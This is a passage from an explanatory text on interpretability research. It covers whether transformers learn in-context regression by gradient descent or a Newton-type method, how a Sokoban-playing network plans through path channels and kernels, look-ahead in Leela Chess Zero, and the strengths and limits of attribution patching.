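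Sensitivities inside the network gave another clue about the algorithm. When each x and its y were separate items in the prompt, a two-layer network first had to combine them. Just before its performance suddenly improved during training, the first layer's output at each item became sensitive to the item next to it but not to the others. Von Oswald and colleagues interpret this as copying. The trained network matched one step of gradient descent, not two, as we would expect if the first layer copies and only the second learns.

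*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) applies the same comparison of sensitivities to classification. It compares trained attention layers without the softmax to a step of gradient descent, and those with the softmax to a step of a related method, kernel gradient descent.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Two procedures that reach the same answer have the same sensitivities at the end, so telling them apart requires their intermediate steps. The earlier division program provides an example. It approached b/a with gradient descent, halving the error at each step. Newton's method instead improves an estimate m of 1/a:

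m ← 2m − am²

The answer is then mb. With a = 2 and b = 6, both methods approach 3. In the table, Newton's method starts from m = 0.25, which gives the same answer as the first step of gradient descent.

| Row | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 2.8125 |
| 4 | 2.8125 | 2.9883 |
| 5 | 2.9063 | 2.99995 |

Successive steps of Newton's method give the answers that gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. If each layer of a network matches twice as many gradient steps as the layer before, the network is progressing like Newton's method.

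Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked for this pattern in a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention, using problems with 20 unknown weights and up to 40 examples. They trained a separate output layer to read a prediction from each layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For each layer, they then found how many steps of each algorithm gave errors most similar to that layer's errors.

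Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method than the layer before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some single layers adding hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues found the same trends when they compared the weights that each layer had in effect fitted.

Another test used problems on which gradient descent and Newton's method behave differently. When the inputs varied 100 times more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same as on the easier problems. This is good evidence that the transformer does not use plain gradient descent, for much the same reason that mazes with loops were good tests of dead-end filling.

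The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. BFGS, another fast method, also advanced in step with the layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss. They prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, but that design would allow only four iterations in 12 layers, so the trained network must reach its answer in some other way.

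The two accounts may also be closer than they look, because part of the disagreement is about what to call the algorithm. GD++, like Newton's method, corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method.

For simpler problems, transformers may learn neither gradient descent nor a Newton-type method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a transformer with linear attention mainly learned to calculate the closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer directly, rather than follow the steps of gradient descent. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) reviews the evidence and lists gradient descent for some architectures and Newton-type methods for others. Transformers may not all use the same algorithm for regression.

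Networks of the same design that agree on ordinary prompts can evidently respond differently to unusual ones. According to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a 2024 study altered prompts to cause errors in transformers and found that the alterations transferred poorly to classical algorithms and to transformers trained from different random starting weights.

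### Doubts about language models

All these networks were trained only on regression or classification problems. Some researchers have claimed that large language models also learn from their prompts by gradient descent, because showing a model examples changes its internal activity in much the same way as training it on those examples does.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt, scored about as high on these similarity measures as trained ones. As in the dead salmon study, the comparison with untrained networks greatly weakens the evidence.

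They also point out that information flows differently in the two processes. Gradient descent adjusts early layers using an error measured at the output, so information travels backwards through the network. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A modified version of gradient descent that respects this limit matched the models significantly better. The models may therefore use some related procedure, but similarity scores alone can't establish that. Fu and colleagues also cite work that argues against the gradient-descent account for real language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) addresses the same question.

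### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Input attributions can't show whether an agent plans, so Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked inside one that plays Sokoban (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). The agent's network has three recurrent layers and runs three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed it to plan.

Researchers trained linear probes to read the agent's plans from its internal state. One probe predicted which direction a box would next be pushed from each square. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, was 86.4 out of 100, and it predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 moves in advance. Another probe predicted which direction the agent itself would move from each square and had an F1 score of 72.3.

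A probe can read information that the network doesn't use, so Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened on the network's internal state. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's score for a different direction to a chosen level, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

| Probe | F1 score | Average success of the intervention | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
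| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The best-case figure counts an intervention as successful if any of the three other directions worked without obviously trapping a box. This accounts for the agent's tendency to avoid ruinous moves, but it also gives each intervention more chances to succeed. By either measure, editing the information about boxes had a large effect on the agent's moves. The information about the agent's own path was fairly easy to read, but editing it had little effect.

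When the network ran for six extra steps before its first move, its success rate rose by 4.7%, and the plan that the probe read became longer and more accurate. The agent had also learned to gain time by walking in circles. During these circles, the probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. Six extra steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles.

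When the agent moves in a circle, the screen looks exactly the same at the end as it did at the start. If the agent then chooses a better move, the cause is its internal state, which a saliency map of the current screen cannot show.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value, though they had low confidence in this conclusion.

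### From probes to the planning mechanism

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the puzzle. They inspected every channel and classified 59 as path channels. In a "box down" channel, for example, high activity on a square means a box there will be pushed down.

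Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the number of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, only slightly more than the best-case figure for the box probe. The improvement was larger for the agent's own movements, from 20.7% with the probe to 53.2% with channel edits.

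Knowing what the channels represent made it possible to interpret the weights between them. These weights form small grids called kernels, which determine how activity on one square affects nearby squares. Some kernels start paths at boxes and targets. Others extend a path by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so the network tends to plan straight paths. Walls produce negative activity, which stops a path and can travel back along it to erase a dead end. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

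Attribution helped to explain how paths stop. Each channel's new activity depends on a sum of contributions from other channels and from the image, so the researchers could read each contribution exactly. They plotted these contributions for each square and found that the kernels that extend a path spilled over onto the target, but signals from the image and from channels that mark targets cancelled the excess.

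The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. When they made the activity at a wall positive, the network drew a path through the wall. On transitions from 512 puzzles, similar edits to channels that hold long-term plans stopped the network from erasing a path in 85.1% of cases, but edits to short-term channels did so in only 48.9%. Removing the kernels through which two directions suppress each other left two rival paths active at once.

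Another test used a puzzle with a path of 13 squares and a path of 7. The network usually picks the shorter path, but the mechanism implies that this is only because shorter paths tend to connect first. The researchers started the network with both paths complete except for two squares each, and it picked the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares, it picked the shorter one.

They also used the account to improve the network. In large puzzles, activity faded before a path was complete. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag puzzles up to 25 squares wide, whereas the original failed above 15. With these kernels scaled up, the network also solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. The paper's main text gives the factor for that puzzle as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4.

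These results change the earlier conclusion about search. The network does develop rival paths and select the one with the stronger activity, but the strength of that activity doesn't measure the path's length or expected reward. Whether this counts as search depends on how loosely we define the value of a plan.

The researchers found path channels and similar kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. But they could not interpret 21 channels in the main network. They also cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. Networks with other designs or trained on other games may learn a different algorithm.

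### Mazes and chess

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found channels that track an agent's goal in a maze, and showed that editing them could partly redirect the agent. This is evidence that the network represents the goal, but it doesn't identify the algorithm that turns the goal into a route.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's search through possible continuations. They ran the network on a chess puzzle and on an altered version of it. They then used activation patching, copying the network's internal activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one, and measured the effect on its choice of move.

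Squares where pieces would land on certain future moves had an unusually large effect. A network that only recognised patterns in the current position would be unlikely to depend so heavily on them. The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the result shows that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often it does so.

The network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles to test whether the look-ahead mechanism fails there or works normally but is overridden. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", gives the answer. Assuming that the mechanism always determines the move would therefore lead to wrong predictions of some of the network's moves.

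### Estimating interventions with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for each part it tests. The version of Leela described in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares separately, so patching every square at every layer takes 960 runs for one position. Gradients can estimate all 960 effects at once. If a is an activation in the original run, a′ is its value in the altered run, and F is the target scalar, such as the log odds of the best move, then:

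effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

The estimate for a part of the network with many activations is the sum of the estimates for each activation. This method, called attribution patching, needs one run on each input and one backward pass. Its formula is close to gradient times input, except that it scores internal activations and uses the altered run as the baseline.

It also has the same weakness. Suppose F = min(a, 1), the saturating function from the earlier discussion of gradients.

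| Original activation | Patched activation | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The estimate is exact in the first row because the function is linear between the two activations. The error in the second row is easy to catch because researchers usually examine the highest scores more closely. The error in the third row is more dangerous because a part that matters gets a score of zero, so nobody looks at it again. Attention can cause this kind of error when one item already receives almost all the attention, because a small change then has almost no effect, but a large one could redirect the attention to other items.

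One way to check the estimate is to actually patch the highest-scoring parts and a random sample of the others. The random sample shows roughly how many important parts the estimate missed. Another option is to average the gradient at several points between a and a′, which amounts to using Integrated Gradients inside the network. As in the earlier saturation example, this gives the correct effect in the third row. Each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

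Like occlusion, real patches applied to one part at a time miss pairs in which either part is enough on its own. A perfect estimate of the patches' effects would miss them too. Finding such pairs requires patching both parts together.

The result of a patch, real or estimated, also applies only to the inputs the researcher ran. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that recent explanations of large language models hold only for the prompt studied. The Sokoban kernels apply the same weights to every square of every puzzle, so an explanation based on them can predict what the network will do in an untested puzzle.
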